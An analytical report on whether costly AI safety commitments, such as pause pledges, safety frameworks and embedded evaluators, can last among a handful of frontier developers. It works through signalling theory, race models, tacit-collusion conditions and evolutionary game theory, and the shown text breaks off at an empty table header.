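# Can costly safety commitments last among a few frontier AI developers?

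## What makes a safety commitment costly, and what it means for one to last

A costly safety commitment is a public promise about safety that a company must give up money, time or market position to keep, or would have to if some stated condition arose. In AI, these promises come mainly from frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. They concern severe harms, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon or automating attacks on critical infrastructure. Commercial rivalry between the developers makes the commitments harder to keep. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of the developers' employees said that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own.

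The number of frontier developers depends on the source. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) refers to the "four biggest AI labs", which endorsed a slower pace of development on 12 September 2026. Later that month, six US companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The longest list is in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It names twelve companies with published safety policies, including Microsoft, Amazon and some much smaller firms, but no Chinese company. The group of four to six matters most here because it is small enough that each company can watch all the others, and one company's choice changes the situation of the rest.

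The developers' commitments take five main forms. Most of the developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and how it will respond if it finds them. Some frameworks contain a pause pledge, a promise to stop training or releasing models if safeguards are inadequate. Developers have also withheld or delayed particular models. They have let outsiders test their systems. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Finally, they have spent money on security. Anthropic, for instance, now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make theft harder, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

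Safety frameworks are conditional. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form, in which a model with capability X must have protections Y, and the developer delays release or further development until those protections are in place. For example, if tests show that a model could coach a non-expert through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that determined users cannot get such coaching from it, and that terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Frameworks vary in practice. Of the twelve that METR compared, nine define capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development.

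### Three kinds of cost

The terms for classifying these commitments come from international relations, where states have long struggled to make promises that their rivals believe. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021) added instalment costs and reducible costs to the two mechanisms scholars already recognised, sunk costs and tied hands. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in a 2023 brief. The definitions below follow *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure other countries about its use of powerful AI. Companies differ from states, but the definitions apply to them fairly easily.

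A decision by Anthropic illustrates three of the four. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that he called the delay very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

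A **sunk cost** is one that the company incurs now, whatever it does later. Examples are the work of fixing the more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities that Anthropic says it has fixed, and the lost weeks once they have passed. A sunk cost does not change which later course is more profitable, but outsiders can infer from it that the company cared enough to incur it. That inference assumes that a careless company would not have done the same, and Patell and Guest show how this assumption can fail. In their setting, an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from looking restrained, so it is always willing to match the expense.

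A **continuing cost** (Quek's instalment cost) falls in the future, either all at once or over time. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from extending its models' capabilities to safety, monitoring and compliance, and UA.News reported that more than 100 were still being moved. Outside evaluators are also a continuing cost, because they need internal records and time from the company's researchers. Under the strict definition, a company must bear an instalment cost whatever it does later. Few of the developers' commitments are that firm, since a company can move the engineers back or let an evaluator's contract lapse. The company therefore decides each month whether to continue, and outsiders can observe some of those decisions.

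A **contingent cost** arises only if a certain condition is met. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if its progress on security by January did not satisfy the company. That possible extension is a contingent cost, and Anthropic itself judges whether the condition is met. The main example is the pause pledge. If a model crosses the stated threshold before the safeguards are ready, the developer either stops and loses ground to its rivals, or continues and loses its good reputation. International relations scholars call this second penalty tying hands, because the promise makes it more damaging to back out. A company that keeps its word avoids that penalty.

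A pledge that imposes costs only once a threshold is reached has a low expected cost when it is made. Suppose a developer sees a one in twenty chance of reaching the threshold within its planning period, and a pause would cost $1 billion. The expected cost of the pledge on the day it is made is $50 million. A developer that privately intends to carry on regardless expects only one twentieth of the reputational damage that breaking the promise would cause. The Carnegie Endowment primer treats this low expected cost as a merit, because people who believe that dangerous capabilities are close can sign up in the hope of real protections, while people who believe such capabilities are far off can sign up expecting to do little more than run tests.

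Until the condition for stopping arises, a company that would stop and one that would not behave the same way, so the pledge stays untested. The developer also usually decides whether the condition has arisen, which means it may never officially arise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, relay Anthropic's admission that it had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that most of the twelve companies use vague phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development. Some frameworks also have a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax a commitment if rivals do not follow a comparable one.

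A pause pledge still has some force. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, but they thought its pledge had raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards. A developer that expects to reach the threshold soon also has to start spending early. Anthropic said that its security, interpretability and other safety teams had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of meeting the next tier of its framework in time. Such preparation turns a contingent cost into money spent, so it is better evidence of intent than the pledge that prompted it. The September endorsements of a slower pace, by contrast, were on their own what game theorists call cheap talk, because they cost almost nothing to make and so reveal little about what the speaker will do.

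Quek's remaining category is the reducible cost, which a company pays up front and can earn back later by its conduct. Patell and Guest suggest escrow, in which a state deposits assets and forfeits them if it breaks its word. A developer could do the same. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms improved credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low.

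### What lasting means

A commitment can last in at least three senses, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

In the first sense, a commitment lasts if no developer gains by dropping it alone. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. The table shows an example with two developers, A and B, who each choose to be safe (keep the commitment) or unsafe (drop it and race). The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

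| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **A is unsafe** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B is safe, developer A earns 4 by being safe and 2 by racing, so A stays safe. If B races, A earns 0 by being safe and 1 by racing, so A races. The same holds for B. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both are safe and one where both race, and both developers are worse off when they race. This is an assurance game, in which each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being safe. On average, A earns 4*p* by being safe and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) by racing, so it does better by being safe when *p* is above one third.

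If the lone racer's payoff rises from 2 to 5, perhaps because being first captures most of the market or because an accident would mainly harm other people, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does. If B stays safe, A gets 4 by staying safe and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by staying safe and 1 by racing. Both therefore race and end up with 1 each when they could have had 4, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Safety is no longer an equilibrium of a single round, though it may become one if the same companies deal with each other repeatedly.

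Suppose the lone racer's payoff is *T*, between 2 and 5. Safety is then A's better choice only if its confidence in B exceeds 1/(5 − *T*). This threshold rises gradually at first, from one third at *T* = 2 to one half at *T* = 3 and two thirds at *T* = 3.5. At *T* = 4, A is indifferent even if it is certain of B. Much of the dispute over whether safety commitments can hold is about the size of *T*, which nobody has measured. Amodei's remark that the leaders are only months apart is a reason to think *T* is not small, since a company could lose its place by pausing briefly.

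Each kind of cost changes the payoff table differently. A sunk cost lowers all of a developer's payoffs equally, so its best choices stay the same. A continuing cost that the developer can stop incurring lowers only the payoffs in the safe row, which makes racing somewhat more attractive. A contingent penalty lowers the payoffs in the unsafe row. In the prisoner's dilemma version, if breaking a pledge lowers either developer's payoff by 1.5 through lost reputation, safety earns 4 against a safe rival and racing earns 3.5. Against an unsafe rival, safety earns 0 and racing earns −0.5, so safety is the better choice in both cases. A competitor clause removes the penalty whenever the rival is unsafe. Racing then earns 1 against an unsafe rival while safety earns 0, and the developers are back in an assurance game. If only one developer has made the pledge, the other races and earns 5, while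 the one that pledged earns 0. Anthropic gave a reason of this kind when it withdrew its pause pledge in February 2026, saying that it would fall behind less careful rivals.

In the second sense, a commitment lasts if outsiders can still use it as a signal to tell careful developers from careless ones. Customers, employees and regulators cannot see how careful a company is, so they go by what it visibly does. Such a signal can lose its value when many developers adopt it. Anthropic's framework was the first when it appeared in September 2023, and publishing it set the company apart. Eleven others have since followed, and California now requires large frontier developers to publish one. The practice looks more secure than ever, but having a framework no longer distinguishes a company. The content of the framework, and whether the company acts on it, might still do so.

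In the third sense, a commitment lasts if it survives imitation and error. Companies often copy whoever seems to be doing well instead of calculating their best reply, and they misjudge one another. Suppose that both developers in the first table are safe and B drops its commitment by mistake. A's best reply is to race. Once A is racing, B's best reply is to keep racing, even after B recognises the mistake. Chance can also lead both developers back to safety. If one turns safe, its rival has a reason to follow, provided that the first can bear a payoff of 0 until the rival does. In the prisoner's dilemma version, the rival has no such reason. These accidents have larger effects when there are few developers, because each one is a larger share of the competition. Among five developers, a single defector makes up a quarter of the competitors that each of the others sees.

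### Copied, kept, diluted, abandoned

Four outcomes describe what has happened to most commitments so far. A commitment is *copied* when another developer makes a comparable one. It is *kept* when the developer carries it out even when doing so becomes costly. It is *diluted* when it keeps its name but requires less, through looser wording, a higher threshold or narrower access. It is *abandoned* when the developer withdraws it or openly breaks it.

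The definition of "kept" is deliberately strict. A pause pledge whose condition has not arisen is merely standing, and counting it as kept would credit the developer for a sacrifice it has never had to make. Commitments with a date are easier to judge because the date arrives whatever the company does, whereas a company can put off declaring that a model is dangerous. The six signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

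Dilution is the hardest of the four to identify, because frameworks are supposed to change. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares them to a minimum viable product, a rough first version released to learn from its faults, and argues that critics should focus more on how often companies revise them than on how rigorous they are. That is a fair point, but a company can present a retreat as learning, and Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell one from the other without a log that explains each change. A workable test is whether the new text permits something the old text ruled out, and whether the company has said so and explained why.

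The test has to apply to each commitment separately, because commitments in the same document can have different outcomes. Anthropic, for example, dropped its pause pledge but kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. A single commitment can also have more than one outcome over time. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal models, records and staff, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, copied the commitment by promising the same "employee level" access. The programme that OpenAI announced in November grants access according to what each evaluation needs, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described it as apparently much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds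 Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. "Diluted" is the right label for now, but OpenAI calls the programme a first phase, and a later phase could change the label.

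## Race models: when self-interested developers restrain each other

Two developers may face an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on their payoffs, which were assumed in the earlier table. Race models are attempts to derive those payoffs from more basic quantities, such as the number of developers, the value of a lead, the danger of going fast, and how much each developer can see of the others. Every developer in these models cares only about its own payoff, so any restraint comes from self-interest.

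### A race that happens once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

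Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and making that win more dangerous reduces its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. Balancing the two effects, each team chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that number is above 1. When teams choose less than complete safety, doubling their number halves the safety each one chooses, because a team in a crowded race seldom wins and so loses little in expectation by making its own win more dangerous.

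If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take precautions and weak ones take risks. If all the capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two teams matters, and the leader takes fewer precautions when its nearest rival is closer. The table gives the probability of disaster from the paper's formulas when *µ* is 2 and *e* is 1.

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
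|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 6 | 67% | 71% | 72% |

Here more teams and more knowledge both raise the risk, though knowledge adds less risk as the number of teams grows. The effect of adding teams can reverse when *µ* is high, meaning that capability matters much more than corner-cutting. At *µ* = 10, with each team knowing only its own capability, two teams run a risk of 1.3% and four teams only 0.5%, because only weak teams cut corners and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. Making the capabilities public would raise the four-team risk to 18%. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. With *e* at 0.5, the risks in the table's four-team row fall to 0%, 36% and 39%.

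However, the warning about knowledge rests on narrow assumptions. The teams learn how lucky their rivals have been just as they make their only choice, so they can't respond later to a rival that cut corners. Frontier developers release new models several times a year and can change course between releases. When developers can respond to each other, watching a rival becomes a way to restrain it.

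### Restraint among firms that keep meeting

Economists mainly see this kind of restraint as a problem, because it lets firms keep prices high without an agreement. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives the standard condition for it. Suppose *n* equal firms sell the same product at a high price and share a profit of *π* in each period. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes all of *π* for one period. After that, every firm sells at cost and earns no profit.

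Let *δ*, the discount factor, be the value today of one euro received next period. Keeping to the high price is worth (*π*/*n*)(1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) = *π*/(*n*(1 − *δ*)) and undercutting is worth *π*, so restraint holds if *δ* is at least 1 − 1/*n*. The minimum *δ* is 0.50 for two firms, 0.75 for four and 0.83 for six. As the number of firms grows, each firm's share of the market shrinks, so it has less to protect and gains more by undercutting.

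These thresholds are fairly mild, so four to six developers are not too many as far as patience is concerned. The maximum discount rate per period is 100% for two firms, 33% for four and 20% for six, where a period is the time the other firms take to respond. If six firms needed a year to notice cheating and retaliate, they could sustain restraint while discounting the future at up to 20% a year. If they needed a month, the limit would be 20% a month.

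Several other lessons from pricing also apply to AI. Slow responses make restraint harder. Two firms that can change their prices only every fourth period need a discount factor of at least 0.84 instead of 0.50. Potential entrants also make restraint harder, because firms lose less by cheating if an entrant may soon eliminate their profits anyway. With a 50% chance of such an entrant in each period, the threshold for two firms rises to 0.67.

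The analogy fails because a developer that cheats by training a better model still has the model when its rivals respond, whereas a price cut is easy to reverse and gives no advantage once a price war starts. The nearest equivalents in the pricing literature are factories and inventions. Ivaldi and colleagues note that when a firm builds capacity it cannot undo, its rivals' retaliation is weaker. They also consider two firms, one of which may make a breakthrough that drives the other out of the market. With a 30% chance of a breakthrough in each period, the discount factor needed to sustain collusion rises from 0.50 to 0.71, and at 50% collusion cannot be sustained however patient the firms are. They judge collusion over research and development "very unlikely", because firms cannot easily monitor each other's projects and the results are uncertain and slow to arrive.

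A race in AI might end in a disaster that ruins even the winner. Developers that believe this have a reason to hold back that firms in a price war lack, because a price war costs firms money but threatens nobody's survival.

### Two firms and a shared danger

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published twelve days after Amodei's call to pace the frontier, builds that reason into a model. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a firm's capability *A* is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. Its hazard rate there is *λ*, the chance per unit of time that it happens if it has not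 happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, firm *i* earns profits at the rate exp(*αA*ᵢ − *βA*ⱼ), where *A*ⱼ is its rival's capability and *α* is greater than *β*. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's, but both firms gain when they advance together. The firms discount future profits at a rate *r*, which must exceed *α* − *β* for total discounted profits to be finite.

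The authors compare two patterns of behaviour. Under racing, both firms go at full speed forever. Under pacing, firms that are level on the safety threshold move up with it at speed *g* and never run any risk. If one of them is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait for it. Which pattern is an equilibrium depends on the hazard:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
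- If *λ* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both are equilibria.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

For a hazard that grows as the firms get further above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace *λ* with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would reduce the payoff from racing by the same amount.

The cutoffs follow from what happens when a firm gives up one unit of capability. A racing firm gains on the threshold at speed 1 − *g*, so the frontier takes 1/(1 − *g*) units of time to regain that unit, and giving it up avoids at most *λ*/(1 − *g*) of accumulated hazard. A firm's log profits fall by *α* if it gives up the unit alone, but by only *α* − *β* if both firms do, because each also benefits from its rival's restraint. Joint restraint is worthwhile once *λ*/(1 − *g*) exceeds *α* − *β*, while restraint against a rival that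 never slows down requires it to exceed *α*. Between the two cutoffs, restraint is worthwhile only if the rival also holds back.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.9, the case lies in the middle range, between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0. Giving up a unit of capability avoids up to 1.8 of hazard. It costs a firm 2 if it acts alone, but only 1 if both firms act together. Permanent pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) = 1/2.5 = 0.400 times current profits to each firm, while racing is worth 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*) = 1/2.9 = 0.345 times current profits. Both firms would therefore be 16% better off pacing.

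Neither firm can get there by slowing down alone. Suppose the firms are level and A drops to speed 0.5 while B keeps racing. B alone now determines the frontier, so a disaster is as likely as before, and A loses ground in the market. If A stays at that speed, its payoff is 0.256, compared with 0.345 if it races.

A firm with a lead can at least gain some safety by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which A is on the safety threshold and B is 0.1 behind. If A moves at speed 0.5, B catches up after 0.2 units of time, and there is no danger in the meantime. If B then continues to race, A's slowdown is worth 0.340, slightly less than racing from the start. If B instead slows down when it draws level, A's slowdown is worth 0.370. A gives up the same amount by waiting in both cases, so whether waiting is worthwhile depends only on what B does later. This is the assurance problem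 again, but here neither firm can remove the danger alone.

The firms' starting point also matters. If they are level but already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and they remain exposed to the hazard while they wait. With the numbers above, they would agree to wait only if they start less than about 0.062 above the threshold, which means a pause of at most about 0.12 time units. If they start further above it, both prefer to race, although they would have paced if they had started on the threshold. Restraint in this model has to begin early, because the firms would not accept a long pause even if both took part.

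Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms give up less growth by keeping to its speed. At *g* = 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so at a hazard of 0.9 pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. At *g* = 0.05, the cutoffs are 0.95 and 1.9, and the same hazard is too low for pacing. Firms in the model cannot affect *g*, but real developers can, as Anthropic tried to do by moving engineers from capabilities to safety work. This gives a pause a benefit that the model leaves out.

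### Trigger strategies and hidden models

The firms keep pacing because of what they expect to happen if one of them stops. In the simplest arrangement, a grim trigger, both firms pace as long as both have always paced, and race forever after any departure. If A speeds up and B sees it at once, both race, and A's payoff falls from 0.400 to 0.345. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, permanent pacing can hold if and only if, at every stage, it is worth at least as much to both firms as mutual racing. Their proof covers a wide range of profit functions, including the exponential one.

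A threat works only if the firm making it would carry it out. Below the upper cutoff, the firm would do so, because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. The grim threat is to race and never return to restraint, so one misread signal would end the restraint permanently. A milder threat, such as racing for a while and then returning to the threshold, might do less damage after a misunderstanding.

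The trigger also relies on B seeing what A does. Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn about a jump in capability only later. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag *L* between developing a model and deploying it. Rivals see the new capability only at deployment, which is also when it starts to affect profits and risk. A firm can therefore race unseen for *L*. By the time its rival reacts, the firm has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps because the rival can go no faster than the firm does.

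With the numbers used so far, a firm that secretly starts racing gets 1/2.4 − *e*^(−2.4*L*) × (1/2.4 − 1/2.9), where *L* is the lag and *e* is now the base of natural logarithms. If the lag is zero, this is 0.345, the value of an open race. If the rival never finds out, it rises to 0.417, which is more than the 0.400 from pacing. Secret racing and pacing are worth the same at a lag of about 0.61, so pacing can last if the lag is shorter and fails if it is longer. At a lag of 0.61, the cheat would have a lead of about 0.30, which makes its profits 36% higher than in a level race.

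The unit of time is arbitrary, so that figure is not an estimate for real laboratories. If the discount rate of 3 applies to a decade, or 30% a year, the critical lag is about six years. If it applies to a single year, the critical lag is about seven months, but the hazard is then an alarming 0.9 a year. The more useful finding is that the critical lag depends strongly on the hazard. Lowering the hazard from 0.9 to 0.7 reduces the critical lag from 0.61 to 0.20. At a hazard of 1.0 or above, pacing lasts however long the lag is, because each firm would rather stay on the threshold even if its rival could never catch it cheating. Transparency therefore matters most when the firms consider the danger serious but not overwhelming.

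Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by tracking a developer's internal progress. This works only if rivals learn what the evaluators find, so the commitment required in the model is closer to mutual inspection than to an audit. An evaluator that reports only to the developer's own board, or is bound by confidentiality, might improve safety in other ways but would not shorten the lag.

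Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but their model concerns a different kind of knowledge. In it, teams learn how close the race is and have one chance to act on it, whereas in the newer model teams learn whether a rival is keeping to its side of an arrangement, and they can respond. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers a third case, in which every developer immediately publishes its research findings on capabilities. Nobody can then get ahead, and in Gan's model the developers slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Reports of how strong a model is would not have that effect, because they leave the lead intact, and they could provoke a rival that had not realised how far behind it was.

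### More firms, different beliefs and smaller disasters

Fudenberg and Koh solve their game for two firms that agree on the hazard. Two-player models are common in this literature; *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, also assumes two identical players and lists this among its limitations. With four to six frontier developers, each of these assumptions needs closer examination.

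Gan models any number of developers and calculates how much a month's delay must reduce accumulated hazard before a developer would accept it. Each developer counts only its own share of the harm but gets the full commercial benefit of arriving early. The required reduction per month of delay is 5.0% with two developers, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. The same formula gives about 14% for six. If one rule bound all the developers, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, because none would lose its place in the race.

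Gan's model also differs on restraint by a single developer. Fudenberg and Koh tie the danger to the most capable system, so when firms are tied, one that slows down alone does not reduce it. In Gan's model, each developer adds its own part of the danger. When three developers race, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one of them cuts its capability research almost to zero, the other two slow down somewhat, and the probability falls to 57%. The same cut by all three would lower it to 6%, so one developer acting alone achieves about 27% of that reduction. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits a loss of control over the most advanced system, while Gan's fits misuse better, because every additional model that can help an attacker is another opportunity.

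These percentages illustrate a mechanism and do not measure anything. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the commercial contest so that the developers would race at the assumed speed. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. But the developers in Gan's model choose their research effort once and cannot change it, so they cannot punish a rival that breaks its pledge. Such punishment sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The results on the number of developers are more informative. They suggest that each extra developer makes cheating more tempting, so the response has to be faster or harsher.

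Disagreement about the hazard does more damage than the number of developers alone. Suppose that A believes the hazard is 0.9 and B believes it is 0.4, with everything else as before. B then values racing at 1/2.4 = 0.417 and pacing at 0.400, so B prefers a race even to perfect mutual restraint. A cannot deter B by threatening to race, because B wants that outcome. B races, and A's best reply from a tie is to race too. Raising A's estimate, even to 5, would not help, because slowing down from a tie would still leave B at the frontier and the danger unchanged. Both firms therefore race as fast as they would if they had dismissed the danger, and an observer could not tell from their speeds alone that one of them was worried.

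Two firms can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether they are in the safe zone. One may expect safety research to progress faster, or place the threshold higher, and so believe it is still in the safe zone while its rival believes they left it long ago. Evidence about the danger that both firms accept could therefore encourage restraint more than a stronger promise from the firm already convinced of the danger.

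A third developer that discounts the hazard has the same effect once it reaches the frontier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which is mainly about states, uses the term "unilateralist's curse" for situations like this, where the least cautious actor determines the outcome. Until the third developer catches up, the danger still depends on the two leaders alone, so by the same reasoning they can gain from pacing together. Their restraint can last roughly as long as the third developer takes to catch up.

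Price-setting firms can keep an impatient rival from undercutting them by giving it more of the market. Ivaldi and colleagues describe three firms, one of which, the maverick, cares less about the future than the other two and would undercut them if all three had equal shares. If the patient firms have a discount factor of 0.8, they can give up enough market share to satisfy a maverick whose discount factor is at least 0.4. A maverick with a lower discount factor would undercut them whatever they offered. AI developers would find this bargain hard to copy, because they cannot easily hand customers to a rival and a larger share of the profits may not satisfy a company whose real aim is to be first.

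The model favours restraint by assuming that a disaster ends both firms' profits. If each disaster instead destroyed half of both firms' future profits, and disasters could recur, a hazard of 0.9 would affect their decisions like one of 0.45, which is below the lower cutoff, and they would race. For a company, many of the harms that safety frameworks address are of this less than total kind. An attack that an AI model made possible could be terrible for its victims and still leave the developer with only a lawsuit and a bad year. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that the firms in their model ignore harm to everyone else, and that firms which counted some of it would restrain themselves more readily. Liability law could have a similar effect by making developers pay for more of the harm.

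If the disaster ruined only the firm that caused it, each firm could protect itself by slowing down, whatever its rival did. It would have less reason to worry about its rival's carelessness, and might even gain from its rival's ruin. If the disaster would ruin both firms, they share an interest in preventing it, but a careful firm cannot protect itself from a careless one.

New entrants weaken restraint here, as they do in pricing. A newcomer starts behind and races to catch up, which the existing firms can tolerate if it will slow down once it has caught up. Restraint therefore lasts only if each newcomer shares the existing firms' view of the danger and trusts them to keep pacing themselves. Barriers to entry are high now because training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, but a pause gives others time to overcome them.

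Growing computing power also makes a long pause harder to maintain. Fudenberg and Koh fix the top speed at 1, but a developer that stops training can keep building data centres, so it could sprint faster after a year's pause than at the start. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines this problem for two countries, one six months behind the other. At the start of a mutual pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's level, and two years later it would need less than six. In this example, the monitoring needed to deter such a breakout becomes too expensive after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the beginning. The exact dates depend on invented payoffs, but companies that paused research while their data centres kept growing would also have to detect cheating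 sooner with every month that passed.

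## Evolutionary models: how a safe practice spreads or dies out in a small population

The firms in the race models foresee how their rivals will respond and choose accordingly. In evolutionary models, a firm instead tries a practice, compares its results with a rival's, and may switch to the rival's practice. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, traces the method to John Maynard Smith and George Price, who used it in 1973 to study contests between animals. A behaviour spreads among animals because those that have it leave more offspring, and among companies because others copy it. The method therefore suits the third sense in which a commitment can last, surviving imitation and error.

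### How copying works

Consider an industry of *N* developers, each either safe or unsafe. Each one competes with all the others in pairs, and its payoff is the average over its rivals. The industry then changes in small steps:

1. A random developer compares its payoff with that of a random rival.
2. It adopts the rival's practice with a probability that depends on the difference.
3. Very occasionally, a developer tries the other practice without copying anyone.

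If *F* is the developer's own payoff and *R* is the rival's, the usual rule sets the probability of copying at 1/(1 + exp(−*β*(*R* − *F*))). Here *β* is the selection strength, meaning how much payoffs influence copying. At *β* = 0 the developer copies half the time, whatever the payoffs. At *β* = 1 it has a 73% chance of copying a rival that earns 1 more and a 27% chance of copying one that earns 1 less. Because developers sometimes copy a rival that earns less, a practice with a higher payoff can die out by chance.

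Most of these models assume that experiments are rare, so that the whole industry has settled on one practice before anyone tries the other again. What matters then is the fixation probability, the chance that a practice adopted by one developer spreads to all of them. Let *D*(*j*) be the payoff of a safe developer minus that of an unsafe one when *j* developers are safe. The fixation probability of a single safe developer in an unsafe industry is

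*ρ* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*βD*(1)) + exp(−*β*[*D*(1) + *D*(2)]) + … + exp(−*β*[*D*(1) + … + *D*(*N* − 1)])).

If payoffs have no influence, every term in the sum equals 1 and the probability is 1/*N*. Each developer's practice is then equally likely to spread to all the others.

The assurance game from the first section, with payoffs of 4 when both are safe, 0 for being safe against an unsafe rival, 2 for the reverse and 1 when both race, gives these averages in an industry of four:

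| Safe developers | Payoff of each safe one | Payoff of each unsafe one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 2.00 |

At *β* = 1, a lone safe developer converts the industry with probability 1/(1 + exp(1.33) + exp(1.67) + exp(1)), or 7.8%. The same calculation in the other direction gives 21% for a lone unsafe developer, almost three times as high. Both figures are below the 25% expected by chance, because each practice does badly when it is rare.

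### Why small numbers favour racing

The reason is that a developer does not compete with itself. If one of four developers is unsafe, it faces three safe rivals, while each safe developer faces two safe rivals and the unsafe one. That difference of one rival is a third of each developer's competition, whereas in a large industry it would hardly matter.

Call the payoffs *a* (both safe), *b* (safe against unsafe), *c* (unsafe against safe) and *d* (both unsafe). When *i* developers are safe, each of them has *i* − 1 safe rivals and *N* − *i* unsafe ones. Each unsafe developer has *i* safe rivals and *N* − *i* − 1 unsafe ones. Adding up the safe developers' advantage over every possible mixture, from one safe developer to *N* − 1, gives

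½[(*N* − 2)(*a* − *d*) − *N*(*c* − *b*)].

The ratio of safety's fixation probability to racing's is exp(*β* times this sum). Safety is therefore more likely than racing to spread only if (*N* − 2)(*a* − *d*) > *N*(*c* − *b*). With *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 2 and *d* = 1, this becomes 3(*N* − 2) > 2*N*, so *N* must be greater than 6.

When developers rarely experiment, the industry is almost always either all safe or all unsafe. The share of time it is all safe equals the fixation probability of safe practice divided by the sum of the fixation probabilities of safe and unsafe practice. In the example, that share is 1/(1 + exp(−(*N* − 6)/2)) at *β* = 1.

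| Developers | A lone safe one converts the rest | A lone unsafe one converts the rest | Long-run share of time all safe |
|---|---|---|---|
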